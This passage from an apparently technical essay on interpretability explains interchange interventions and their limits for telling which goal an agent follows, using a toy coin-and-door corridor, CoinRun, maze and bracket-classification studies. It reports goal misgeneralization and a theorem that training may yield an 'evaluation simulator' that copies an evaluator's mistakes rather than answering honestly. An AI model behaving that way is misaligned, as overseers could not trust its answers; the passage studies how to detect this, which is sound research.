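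z = a_b + cos²θ (a_s − a_b) + sin θ cos θ (b_s − b_b),

where the subscripts b and s stand for base and source. The table lists one swap of each kind, and the last column gives the directions for which the agent's choice matches the coin model's label.

| Base → source | What changes | Coin label | Door label | Directions that pass with the coin label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL → RR | Both, together | right | right | −22.5° to 67.5° |
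| LL → RL | Only the coin | right | left | −45° to 45° |
| LL → LR | Only the door | left | right | All except 45° |
| LR → RL | Both, in opposite directions | right | left | −67.5° to 22.5° |

The remaining swaps don't narrow the range further, so the directions that pass every test are those from −22.5° to 22.5°. On training pairs alone, the range was twice as wide and extended well past the halfway point between coin and door.

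The best direction also moves when all 16 ordered pairs have equal weight, and the cross-entropy loss is then lowest at 0°, the coordinate the agent reads. Tilting the direction towards the door's coordinate increases the effect of the swap when the door and coin move together, and reduces it when they move in opposite directions. A reduction raises the loss more than an equal increase lowers it, so any tilt raises the total loss. If ordinary pairs dominate the data, the best direction moves back towards 22.5°, so the new pairs need substantial weight in the search.

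The door hypothesis now fails. With door labels, no single direction gets more than 10 of the 16 swaps right. Copying the whole state gets 8 right with door labels and all 16 with coin labels. This perfect score shows that the coin's side drives the output, but finding where the network stores it requires intervening on a small subspace.

If the search had used only LL, RR and LR, every direction between −22.5° and 45° would have passed all the swaps among them. The direction at 30° is in this range, though it gives the door's coordinate a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.87 for the coin's. On the held-out swap from LR to RL, that direction gives z = 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37, and the agent walks left when it should walk right. New episodes of LL, RR and LR would not have revealed this error.

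### CoinRun and its baselines

Researchers first tested trained agents on distinguishing inputs by observing only their behaviour. In CoinRun, the game mentioned at the start, the player begins at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reported that an agent trained on 100,000 such levels ignored the coin when it was moved.

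Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. They counted failures of capability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures of objective, in which it reached the end of the level without the coin. Failures of objective became less common as the percentage of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose.

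A count of collected coins would have been misleading without this distinction. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent in the same way and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A simple policy of moving right with random jumps got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way, and an agent adapted to pursue the coin got it in only 71.70%. The standard agent's score was therefore much closer to that of the simple policy than to that of the adapted agent. In some levels, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

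Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but other variables still agree. The agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues separated these two possibilities by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

The same network has two outputs that read from shared layers: an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, even though the actor went past it, and they did not differ significantly depending on whether a coin was visible. An interchange experiment on such a network has to specify which output it measures, because a direction could pass the test for one output and fail it for the other.

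The results of such tests are hard to predict. Koch and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow gem in a maze, so colour and shape were perfectly correlated. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always chose the yellow star. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger version of this test on 108 maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

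Their design is a good model for a behavioural test. It used all 276 pairs of 24 objects for 100 episodes each, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences on inputs not covered in training.

Brown and Young also trained some agents on two goals, one after the other, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. A table of value pairs that covers only the last stage of training can therefore omit data that shaped the agent's goal.

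### How many distinguishing inputs training needs

A training set with a few distinguishing inputs doesn't guarantee that the agent learned the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *distinguishing* by an amount C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than C.

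Suppose training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. They prove in their first theorem that if distinguishing levels make up a share of at most ε, some policy meets this standard but pursues the proxy after deployment. Pursuing the proxy in those rare levels lowers its average reward by at most ε.

Their second theorem concerns *regret*, the gap between a policy's reward in a level and the best reward possible there. Training can try to minimise regret on the worst mixture of levels an adversary could choose, instead of averaging over a fixed set of levels. Any policy within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture, including one with only distinguishing levels. If the policy pursued the proxy, the adversary would choose the levels where doing so loses the most reward.

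Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three grid worlds. Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10% to prevent the failure in two of them, and about 1% in the third, where the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese on it. They read the CoinRun result as showing that 2% was enough in that game. The necessary share evidently depends on the task.

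Training methods that search for high-regret levels needed fewer distinguishing levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods learned the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels. They had more trouble in the third environment, where the agent collects keys to open chests. One method did worse there than ordinary training because it estimated regret from the highest reward obtained so far, and the agent rarely obtained a high reward in the distinguishing levels. With exact regret values, that method succeeded at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested. A variant that could edit ordinary levels into distinguishing ones could succeed even when it started with none.

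A similar search could help build test inputs, since researchers can run it without knowing the proxy in advance. However, it requires a simulator and a reliable reward for the true goal. High regret can also mean that a level is too hard for the agent, so the competence check is still necessary.

### Moving the cheese

Mini and colleagues combined a behavioural test with patching on their 3.5-million-parameter maze network. They started with 10,000 mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere, and kept those where the cheese was outside the top-right block used in training and the route to it branched off from the route to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

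That figure doesn't fit "always go to the cheese", "always go to the corner", or the third rule discussed earlier, that the mouse goes to the cheese only inside the training region. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes diverge predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by, even after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it.

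Mini and colleagues looked for where the network represents the cheese's position by moving the cheese around a maze while keeping the walls and the corner the same. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese.

They then swapped all 11 channels between mazes. When the source had its cheese in a different place from the base, the swap changed the most probable move at the branching point in 40% of 200 mazes. As a control, they used sources with different walls but the cheese in the same place, and the swap changed that move in 11% of mazes. The control matters because any swap between two mazes copies more than the cheese's position. The difference supports the claim that these channels affect the move mainly by carrying the cheese's position, though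 the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

Editing the channels directly had a similar effect. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a large positive value often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability of each correct move along the path to each square. In 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square gave a higher probability than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find.

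These 2023 experiments used visual inspection rather than a learned rotation, but they tested how the network represents cheese in places where cheese never appeared during training.

### Whether behaviour is enough

Once the coin and the door are at opposite ends of the corridor, the experimenter can put the agent there and see where it walks. If the only question is which object the agent walks to in corridors like that one, this behavioural test is enough, and it takes less work and is easier to interpret than patching. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites gaps between an agent's internal model of the world and its actual environment as a further limit on what observers can infer about its goal. An agent that walks away from the coin may not have the coin as its goal, or may not have registered where the coin is.

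Patching can help with that ambiguity and with questions about how the network reaches its choice. Consider an agent that stores the door's side, b, and a flag, d, which is +1 if the coin and the door are on the same side and −1 otherwise. Its output is z = b × d, which equals the coin's side in all four kinds of episode, so the agent behaves exactly like the coin-follower.

Swaps distinguish the two agents. In the coin-follower, copying coordinate a from RL into LL makes the agent walk right. In the agent with the flag, copying the door's coordinate between the same episodes changes nothing, because the door is on the left in both, but copying the flag makes the agent walk right. When copying from RR into LL, only the door's coordinate has an effect, so no single direction in this agent passes both tests. The difference could matter in deployment, because if fog kept the flag at +1, this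 agent would walk to the door, and its behavior in the four clear corridors would not have revealed that.

Two variables can also contribute to one choice. With readout 0.7a + 0.3b, the agent walks to the coin in every corridor, but its z is 0.4 in RL and 1 in RR. An experimenter who can see z will notice the door's influence without patching. Copying b alone from RR into RL raises z by 0.6, which also locates that influence in b.

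Mini and colleagues found signs of two such influences in the maze network. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's states with and without cheese in the same maze. Subtracting it from the network's state during a run made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese. Adding a "corner vector", built from mazes whose top-right ends differed in height, made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. But each vector worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector didn't increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector didn't reduce corner-seeking.

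Swaps are less informative about a variable the network represents but doesn't use. The coin-follower's second coordinate holds the door's side, yet copying it never changes where the agent walks. A swap can detect it only if another output depends on it. In CoinRun, a swap that changed the critic's estimate but not the actor's move would reveal information that the actor doesn't use. Without such an output, the experimenter can only check whether the coordinate tracks the door across the four kinds of episode, which shows that the information is present but not that anything uses it.

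### What new inputs reveal about training

Even if all these results are correct, they may not describe what the agent was doing in training, because separating the coin from the door might itself cause the agent to use a different computation.

Part of this doubt is about what the question "Was the agent following the coin?" means. It can mean "Would the agent have walked elsewhere if the coin had been elsewhere?" Moving the coin while keeping the rest of the corridor the same tests that. The weights are frozen, so the agent being tested is the one that training produced.

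The question can also be about which internal quantity determined the agent's steps in ordinary episodes, and the doubt about testing with new inputs is stronger in that case. The agent with the flag follows the coin in every corridor, but its flag never changed in training, and all the variation in its output came from the door's coordinate. Its behaviour in the new corridors depends on a part of the network that was constant in training.

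A direction learned from distinguishing pairs can be tested separately on ordinary pairs, on distinguishing pairs, and on swaps between the two groups. In the coin-follower, the 0° direction passes all three tests. In the agent with the flag, a direction that works for one group fails for another. If a direction passes every test, the simplest explanation is that the same part of the state has the same function in both settings, though this is still an inference.

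*Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports a test on directions that carry the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The experimenters learned the directions on prompts with the original option letters, then froze them and changed the labels. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every learned subspace moved the answer correctly in 100% of pairs. With digits in the base prompt, the figure fell to about half, even though the model answered such questions well. So a model can answer a new kind of input well without relying on the same location to the same extent.

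It can also help to change the inputs gradually from those used in training. If the experimenter moves the coin away from the door one tile at a time, a sudden change in behaviour or in the success of the swap shows where the original account stops being correct. The maze network's dependence on distance shows that an agent may have no single goal to find. In that case, the result has to include the conditions, such as how far away the cheese was.

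### When every input is available

Testing on inputs where the coin and the door differ can show which one drives the output, because the two hypotheses predict different behaviour on those inputs. But it can't tell apart algorithms that give the same output on every possible input and also predict the same results for the available swaps. The small "exclusive or" network of Méloux and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how many such explanations can remain.

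With four possible inputs, an exhaustive test of one variable needs 16 ordered pairs of base and source. For each of the two algorithms, Méloux and colleagues tried every assignment of its variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments that had 100% interchange intervention accuracy and for which no other perfect assignment mapped more of the neurons' values to the same variables.

They also worked in the other direction, first looking for *circuits*, parts of the network that perform the whole task by themselves. The network had 85 perfect circuits. For each one, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, 45,543 in total.

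Some of these explanations are very similar. In another network of the same size, four of the 56 formulas tested for "exclusive or" had perfect assignments. One formula amounts to "at least one input is true, but not both", and another to "not both and not neither". An experimenter who wants to predict the network's output has little reason to choose between them. Other explanations differ in where they place a variable, which matters to anyone who plans to monitor or edit that variable.

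When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these counts, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

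Enumerating circuits is impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues did so for part of a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone, which have three neurons each. The researchers suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is prediction or control. An experimenter with all four kinds of episode could establish that the corridor agent follows the coin and still have several equally good accounts of how it does so.

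## Trying to separate the variables without such inputs

A corridor with the coin and the door at opposite ends is easy to build, but other distinguishing inputs can be unavailable. The experimenter may not know which proxy to separate from the goal, or may know but be unable to create an input that separates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in distinguishing levels once they have identified them, and note that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. The code-judging agent from earlier is an example, since the engineer can't recognise the programs that would separate its two possible goals.

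### What behaviour in training leaves open

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved a limit on what training can guarantee in such cases. A *training strategy*, in their sense, consists of a reward function, a way of choosing training data, and a learning algorithm. The reward can depend only on variables the developers observe. The theorem is about an agent that answers questions and an evaluator who marks the answers, and it makes three assumptions:

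- The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training distributions but does make some elsewhere.
- The strategy is indifferent between agents that are optimal in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it could return any of them.

Under these assumptions, the strategy may return not an honest agent but an "evaluation simulator", which predicts what the evaluator will say. This follows from the general result on ambiguous goals described earlier. Because the evaluator is always correct in training, the simulator is optimal there, but elsewhere it repeats the evaluator's mistakes.

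The third assumption matters most, because the theorem would not apply to a training process that reliably favoured honest agents. Adding hard cases with wrong labels makes things worse, because if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, then under some further conditions every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator. So inputs that distinguish the two variables are useful in training only if someone can label them correctly.

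The theorem doesn't cover methods that read a network's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from interpretability methods for future work. But reading the internals isn't enough by itself, because swaps between training inputs give "coin" and "door" the same labels. The experimenter has to add an assumption, which could be about where the two cues enter the network, how the network divides its internal state, or what a part of that state represents on other data.

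### Patching where the cues enter

The coin and the door occupy different pixels, and the experimenter knows which are which, so one option is to patch at the input. The experimenter starts with a base picture that has everything on the left and a source picture that has everything on the right. They copy the coin's pixels from the source into the base, along with the empty floor that replaces the coin on the left, and leave the door's pixels unchanged.

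The swap produces a picture of a corridor with the coin on the right and the door on the left. The network receives only pixels, so running it on this picture is the same as running it on a new input. The swap identifies the variable only because it creates an input on which the two variables differ. An experimenter who can make this picture can simply show it to the agent and watch where it walks.

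For the agent that judges code, there may be nothing to copy. Whether a program is correct and whether the engineer would approve it both depend on the same text, so no group of tokens holds information about only one of them.

Patching a little later in the network looks like a compromise, but it gives up the knowledge that made the method work. Let the input to the toy network be (p, q), with p for the coin's side and q for the door's side. Here are two networks with the same readout, z = a:

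| Network | First coordinate, a | Second coordinate, b | State when both are on the right | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | p | q | (+1, +1) | the coin |
| Second | q | p | (+1, +1) | the door |

On training inputs, p equals q, so the networks have identical internal states. Every swap of a or b therefore has the same effect in both. Copying p alone from a right-hand source into a left-hand base separates the networks only if it is done at the input, where it makes the first network walk right and the second walk left.

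In a trained network, the link between a location and a cue usually weakens over several layers. In a convolutional network, which processes images, each number in the first layer depends on a small window of pixels. This window grows with every layer and soon covers both the coin and the door, because they are next to each other. In a language model, the state at the word that gives the coin's side can include information about the door as soon as attention moves that information there.

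Word order gives a partial exception. Most language models only pass information forwards, so if the text describes the coin before the door, the model's state at that point can't depend on the door in any layer. An experimenter can copy that state and know it came from the coin's description alone. But if the copy is inserted in the middle layers, the states at later words may already contain the coin's old position, and the run then contains both the old position and the new one.

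Calculating a gradient seems to avoid the need for mixed pictures, but it identifies the variable only if the response to a tiny change predicts the response to moving the coin to the other end. The experimenter runs an ordinary episode and calculates how fast z would change if the coin's or the door's pixels changed slightly. For the first network in the table, the gradient is 1 for the coin and 0 for the door, which is right. The method fails for the agent from the previous section that stores the door's side and a flag for whether the objects are together, if a sharp threshold sets the flag. A tiny change to the coin's pixels then doesn't change the flag, so the gradient is zero for the coin and nonzero for the door, even though the agent walks to the coin when the two are apart.

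### Searching for two separate parts

Another approach doesn't use the pixels. The experimenter assumes that the network keeps the two variables in two perpendicular parts of its state, and has DAS search for both parts at once. The labels come from a rule for combining the parts, such as "the first part alone determines the action" or "walk right only if both parts are on the right" (AND). The experimenter fits several rules, keeps those with a perfect IIA, and checks what each predicts for a mixed state.

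In the toy network, if the first part lies along the angle θ, the second lies along θ + 90°. We can work out which angles pass for each agent when the search swaps the first part, the second part, or both between training episodes:

| Agent | Readout | Angles that pass with "first part decides" | Angles that pass with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | a | −22.5° to 67.5° | none |
| Door-follower | b | 22.5° to 112.5° | none |
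| AND agent | a + b − 1 | 15° to 75° | within 15° of either axis |

Searching with training inputs does reveal something about the agent, because only the AND agent can pass with the AND rule. But the AND agent also gets a perfect score with the rule "first part decides". At 45°, the first part contains everything that varies in training, so swapping it swaps the whole state, and swapping the second part changes nothing. An experimenter who tried only "first part decides" would conclude that one variable controls the agent and the other has no effect.

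So the experimenter has to assume that two separate parts exist, that the parts the search returns are the ones the network uses, and that each holds one of the two cues. The 45° split passes for all three agents even though it satisfies neither of the last two assumptions.

Even if the search finds the right split, it can't determine which variable is which, because exchanging their names leaves every label unchanged. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves a similar result. Suppose a learner sees the effects of several interventions, each on a single hidden variable, and knows which interventions share a target. This is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a permutation of the variables. The learner can group the interventions by target and number the groups, but the numbering is arbitrary. This doesn't matter if the hidden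 variables never had names, but in the corridor the experimenter wants to know which of the two is the coin.

### Naming a part with other data

The experimenter could use a different task to identify which variable a direction carries. Suppose that before its developers trained it in the corridor, the agent learned a game in which coins and doors appeared in all combinations. The experimenter can use that game to learn the direction in the agent's activations that carries the coin's side. They then hold that direction fixed and swap the activations along it between ordinary corridor episodes. If the agent changes course, they conclude that it follows the coin.

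A language model offers more material of this kind, since its pretraining text covers far more situations than any later task. For the code-judging agent, that text might include old bug reports in which a reviewer approved a program that later turned out to be faulty. Because the program was approved but incorrect, such reports are distinguishing inputs for the two concepts, though not for the agent's choices in its own task.

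Identifying the variable this way depends on the assumption that the direction encodes the coin's side in the corridor as it did in the earlier game. If it does, the method works in the toy network, where the coin's direction is 0° and swapping along it turns the coin-follower around but not the door-follower.

Learning the coin's direction in the earlier game and swapping along it in the corridor fails if the network reuses the same coordinate for something else. Suppose coordinate a holds the coin's side in the game and the door's side in the corridor, with z = a in both. The direction learned in the game is still 0°, and swapping along it in the corridor still turns the agent around. The experimenter concludes that the agent follows the coin, when it follows the door. Checking the coordinate's values on corridor episodes wouldn't expose the mistake, because the coin and the door are always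 on the same side there, so a is +1 whenever the coin is on the right, just as it would be if a held the coin's side.

Networks can change their codes between settings, as the multiple-choice experiments with digits as option labels suggested. Still, this is the most promising of the three approaches, because the experimenter can gather evidence for its assumption. If the coin's direction stays the same across a dozen other games, it is more likely to be the same in the corridor. Results from the corridor can count against the assumption, for instance if a doesn't track the shared side at all, but they can't confirm it.

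### States that the network never produces

Even when the direction is correctly named and the swap succeeds, the swap produces a mixed state. The agent's response to that state may be weak evidence of how the network normally works, or of what the agent would do in a real corridor with the objects apart.

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often patching creates unnatural states and when this matters. They prove that a set of states is closed under swaps of individual coordinates only if it contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. If natural states fill a disc of radius r, for example, a swap can land as far as 1.41r from the centre. The corridor is an extreme case because its natural states are (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), so half of the four possible combinations are missing.

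Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-expresses states as a few active features), and Boundless DAS, a variant of DAS. They used the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to form another. For all three methods, patched states were further from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other.

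They consider some of these divergences harmless, because the unnatural part of a patched state can't affect the output if it lies in directions that the later layers ignore. The harmful cases involve what they call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but respond to the patched state. In one of their examples, a patch moves a small network's decision from class B to class A as intended. For one of the two inputs from class B, the change depends entirely on a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. Dormant directions, which came up in the dispute over DAS, can have the same effect.

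#### A hidden pathway in the corridor

Here is a version for the corridor. Let both coordinates hold the door's side, and let the readout be

z = b + 3 max(0, a − b − 1).

In every real corridor, a equals b, so the second term is zero and the agent walks to the door. Patching one coordinate at a time between training episodes gives these results:

| Base → source | Copied | Patched state | Second term | z | Agent walks |
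|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left → right | a | (+1, −1) | 3 | 2 | right |
| left → right | b | (−1, +1) | 0 | 1 | right |
| right → left | a | (−1, +1) | 0 | 1 | right |
| right → left | b | (+1, −1) | 3 | 2 | right |

Copying both coordinates gives the source's answer. All of these results fit the rule "walk right if either object is on the right" (OR), with the coin assigned to one coordinate and the door to the other. An experimenter who accepted that rule would expect the agent to walk right in a corridor with the coin on the right and the door on the left, but the agent would walk left.

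The swaps correctly measured the network's response to (+1, −1). The mistake was assuming that a corridor with the objects apart would produce that state.

Checking that patched states look natural doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, because a natural state can still differ from the one the missing input would have produced. In the earlier example of the agent with the flag, the state (b, d) consists of the door's side and the flag. Even if the experimenter knows that b holds the door's side, copying b from a right-hand source into a left-hand base gives (+1, +1), an ordinary training state. The agent walks right, so it seems to follow the door. But in a real corridor with the coin on the left and the door on the right, the flag would change as well, giving (+1, −1), and the agent would walk left to the coin.

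#### The proposed remedy

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the search. For each swap, they collect natural states in which the high-level variables already have the values that the patched state is supposed to have, and average them to get a target, h_CL. The penalty grows with the distance from the target and with the angle to it:

½‖h_patched − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h_patched, h_CL).

On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. The paper also tests a version that applies to each variable's subspace separately, on artificial data with two variables. Training on this version alone gave an IIA of 0.999, compared with 0.997 for ordinary DAS, and reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The learned alignments also transferred better to groups of classes left out of the search.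 The paper warns that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it recommends reporting the divergence and repeating the intervention in different contexts.

In the artificial data, a variable with two values and a variable with five appeared in all ten combinations, so natural states were available as targets. When two variables are perfectly correlated, some combinations of their values never occur, so there are no natural states to average into a target for them. In the language-model experiment, the dataset contained few suitable targets, so Grant and colleagues generated a new text for each swap. The equivalent in the corridor would be to build an input on which the two variables differ.

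With a one-variable model, the penalty can be calculated, but minimising it gives the wrong direction. If the only variable is the coin's side, the target for "right" is the natural state (+1, +1). For a left-hand base and a right-hand source, only the 45° direction produces exactly that state, so the penalty is lowest at an equal mixture of coin and door, whichever the agent follows. Moving a mixed state to the nearest point on the line between the natural states doesn't work either, because (+1, −1) becomes (0, 0), where neither a coin-follower nor a door-follower prefers a side.

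### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. If mechanisms found on familiar inputs usually predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, an experimenter might reasonably accept some risk. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly after the form of the prompt changed.

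The five tasks were picking the name that appears only once in a sentence, judging whether a price falls within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Each task had two kinds of unfamiliar prompt. In the price task, for example, one kind had a different currency symbol and the other had typing errors.

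Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, has three steps:

1. Use DAS on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find where it stores an important variable, such as the city's country.
2. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt, and copy that part of its state into several familiar base prompts.
3. Check how well the patched outputs match what the high-level model predicts, given the answer to the unfamiliar prompt. A good match suggests that the usual mechanism produced the answer, and so that the answer is right.

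Each method's score was its *AUC-ROC*, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. On unfamiliar prompts, counterfactual simulation improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods and did best on eight of the ten changes. With a different currency symbol, it scored 0.856, while the model's own confidence scored 0.631.

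Counterfactual simulation's advantage over the model's confidence depended on how much the change reduced the model's accuracy. In one version of the country task, the prompt began with two example cities from the same country. When that country was Vietnam, the model was nearly as accurate as before, and both methods scored 0.93. When it was Suriname, accuracy fell much further, and the score for confidence dropped to 0.74 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

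This is good evidence that a part of the state can keep its function when the surroundings change, which is what naming a part with other data requires. It isn't evidence about perfectly correlated variables, because the important variables already varied in the familiar prompts. The price and both ends of the range were numbers drawn from 0 to 20, so a price could be too low, too high or within the range. The cities came from 158 countries. Huang and colleagues deliberately changed only conditions irrelevant to solving the task, and none of the changes separated two variables that had always agreed before.

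Their method also starts by running the model on the unfamiliar input, so it requires that input, though not the right answer. A high IIA on familiar prompts wasn't always enough, because some parts of the early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes those parts equally well whether its final answer is right or wrong.

#### Two rules that agree on all the training data

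In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied a case much closer to the corridor. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit all one million training strings equally well. The counting rule accepts a string with as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The rules disagree on strings such as "))((", which appeared only in the final test.

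Most of the models followed one rule or the other on the test strings. As a sign of the nesting rule, the experimenters looked for attention heads whose attention on training strings distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings. A similar sign worked for 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions. In that task, a rule based on word order and a rule based on sentence structure agreed throughout training.

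So internal evidence from training inputs can predict which of two tied rules a network will follow. But these rules were less closely tied than the variables in the corridor. They always agreed on whole training strings, but the nesting rule depends on a running comparison at every position, and that comparison varied within the strings. The coin's side and the door's side are single values, with no similar variation to look for.

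The prediction also rests on a regularity across many models, which Li and colleagues could check because they had the test strings. Someone with one agent and no distinguishing inputs would have to look for such a regularity in other agents. They could train those agents in a similar environment where the coin and the door can be moved apart, find an internal feature that correlates with following the coin, and look for it in the original agent. This assumes that the feature indicates the same behavior in both environments.

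Interventions were a less reliable guide than the attention patterns. When the experimenters disabled the heads, they found that some types suppressed the nesting rule, even though the presence of those heads predicted it. In the models trained on English questions, disabling the heads did not change behaviour on new sentences. Across the bracket models, the effect that disabling a head had on training strings correlated only weakly with its effect on new ones. These experiments removed heads instead of swapping values between runs, so they don't show that interchange interventions would do as badly. But they are a reason not to assume that a causal effect measured on training inputs will be the same on other inputs.

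A few of the bracket models followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket and rejected the rest. They can't have relied on this shortcut on the training strings, because they classified those almost perfectly and the shortcut gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the models picked it up early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings.

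## Judging a claim that the variables have been told apart

Suppose a team studies the corridor agent and reports that "the network represents the coin, IIA 98%". Five checks help a reader decide whether the evidence supports "the coin" or only "the coin or the door". The first three require only the team's test pairs and the agent's choice after each swap, while the last two require access to the network.

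### Score the rival on the same pairs

The reader first works out the door model's counterfactual label for every test pair and counts how often the agent's choice matched it. Both models should use the same rule.

If the door model also scores about 98%, the experiment isn't evidence for the coin over the door. The coin model will outscore models that are easy to beat, such as one in which the agent always walks left, but that doesn't help decide between the coin and the door. If the team published neither a score for the door model nor the data to compute one, the reader has no reason to prefer "coin" to "door".

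### Count the pairs on which the hypotheses disagree

Two models can get the same score because the network uses both variables, or because the test pairs can't separate them. A reader can find out which by counting the *distinguishing pairs*, for which the two models give different labels. Their share of all pairs, r, limits how far apart the two scores can be.

Let y_i be the network's output after the swap on pair i, and let a_i and b_i be the labels from the coin model and the door model. With N pairs and one fixed alignment,

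IIA_coin − IIA_door = (1/N) Σ (1[y_i = a_i] − 1[y_i = b_i]),

where 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. When the two labels are equal, the two terms cancel. When they differ, the output can match at most one of them, so the pair contributes 1, −1 or 0. Only the distinguishing pairs contribute anything, which gives

|IIA_coin − IIA_door| ≤ r.

The alignment has to be the same for both models because y_i depends on which part of the state the experimenter swaps. If the team ran a separate search for each hypothesis, the best scores the searches could reach still differ by at most r. Scoring the best coin alignment with door labels lowers its score by at most r, and the best door alignment scores at least that high. If the two searches end more than r apart on the same pairs, the lower-scoring one missed a better alignment.

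As shown earlier, swapping the candidate variable alone can give different labels only if the source is a distinguishing input. In the original corridor, the output depends only on the swapped variable, so every such source produces a distinguishing pair. If 1% of the sources are distinguishing and the team pairs inputs at random, r is about 1%. r would be smaller if something else could override the side, for example if the agent stood still whenever the lamp was off.

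Suppose the team tested 10,000 pairs, of which 100 were distinguishing. Each of these three agents has an IIA of 98% for the coin:

| Agent | Correct on the 9,900 ordinary pairs | Matches the coin label on the 100 distinguishing pairs | Coin IIA | Door IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,700 | 100 | 98% | 97% |
| Second | 9,750 | 50 | 98% | 98% |
| Third | 9,800 | 0 | 98% | 99% |

The first agent matches the coin label on every distinguishing pair and the third matches the door label on all of them, yet their reported scores are the same. A score of 98% allows 200 failures, twice the number of distinguishing pairs.

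We can also work out when a high overall score would be enough. Let q be the share of distinguishing pairs on which the output matches the coin label. Even if every failure falls on a distinguishing pair,

q ≥ 1 − (1 − IIA_coin)/r.

With an IIA of 98% and r at 1%, the right-hand side is −1, so the inequality gives no information. At this IIA, it guarantees that the coin wins most of the distinguishing pairs only if r is above 4%. If all four kinds of episode are equally common among the sources, r is 50% and q is at least 96%, so the same IIA would be strong evidence for the coin.

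If the team has no distinguishing pairs, it has to look for some. Khanzadeh and colleagues define this search as finding the smallest intervention on which two models' outputs differ. They contrast it with the more familiar search for a small change that flips one model's output. Moving the coin and the door together to the other end would flip the outputs of both the coin model and the door model, so it wouldn't distinguish them.

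### Report the score on those pairs alone

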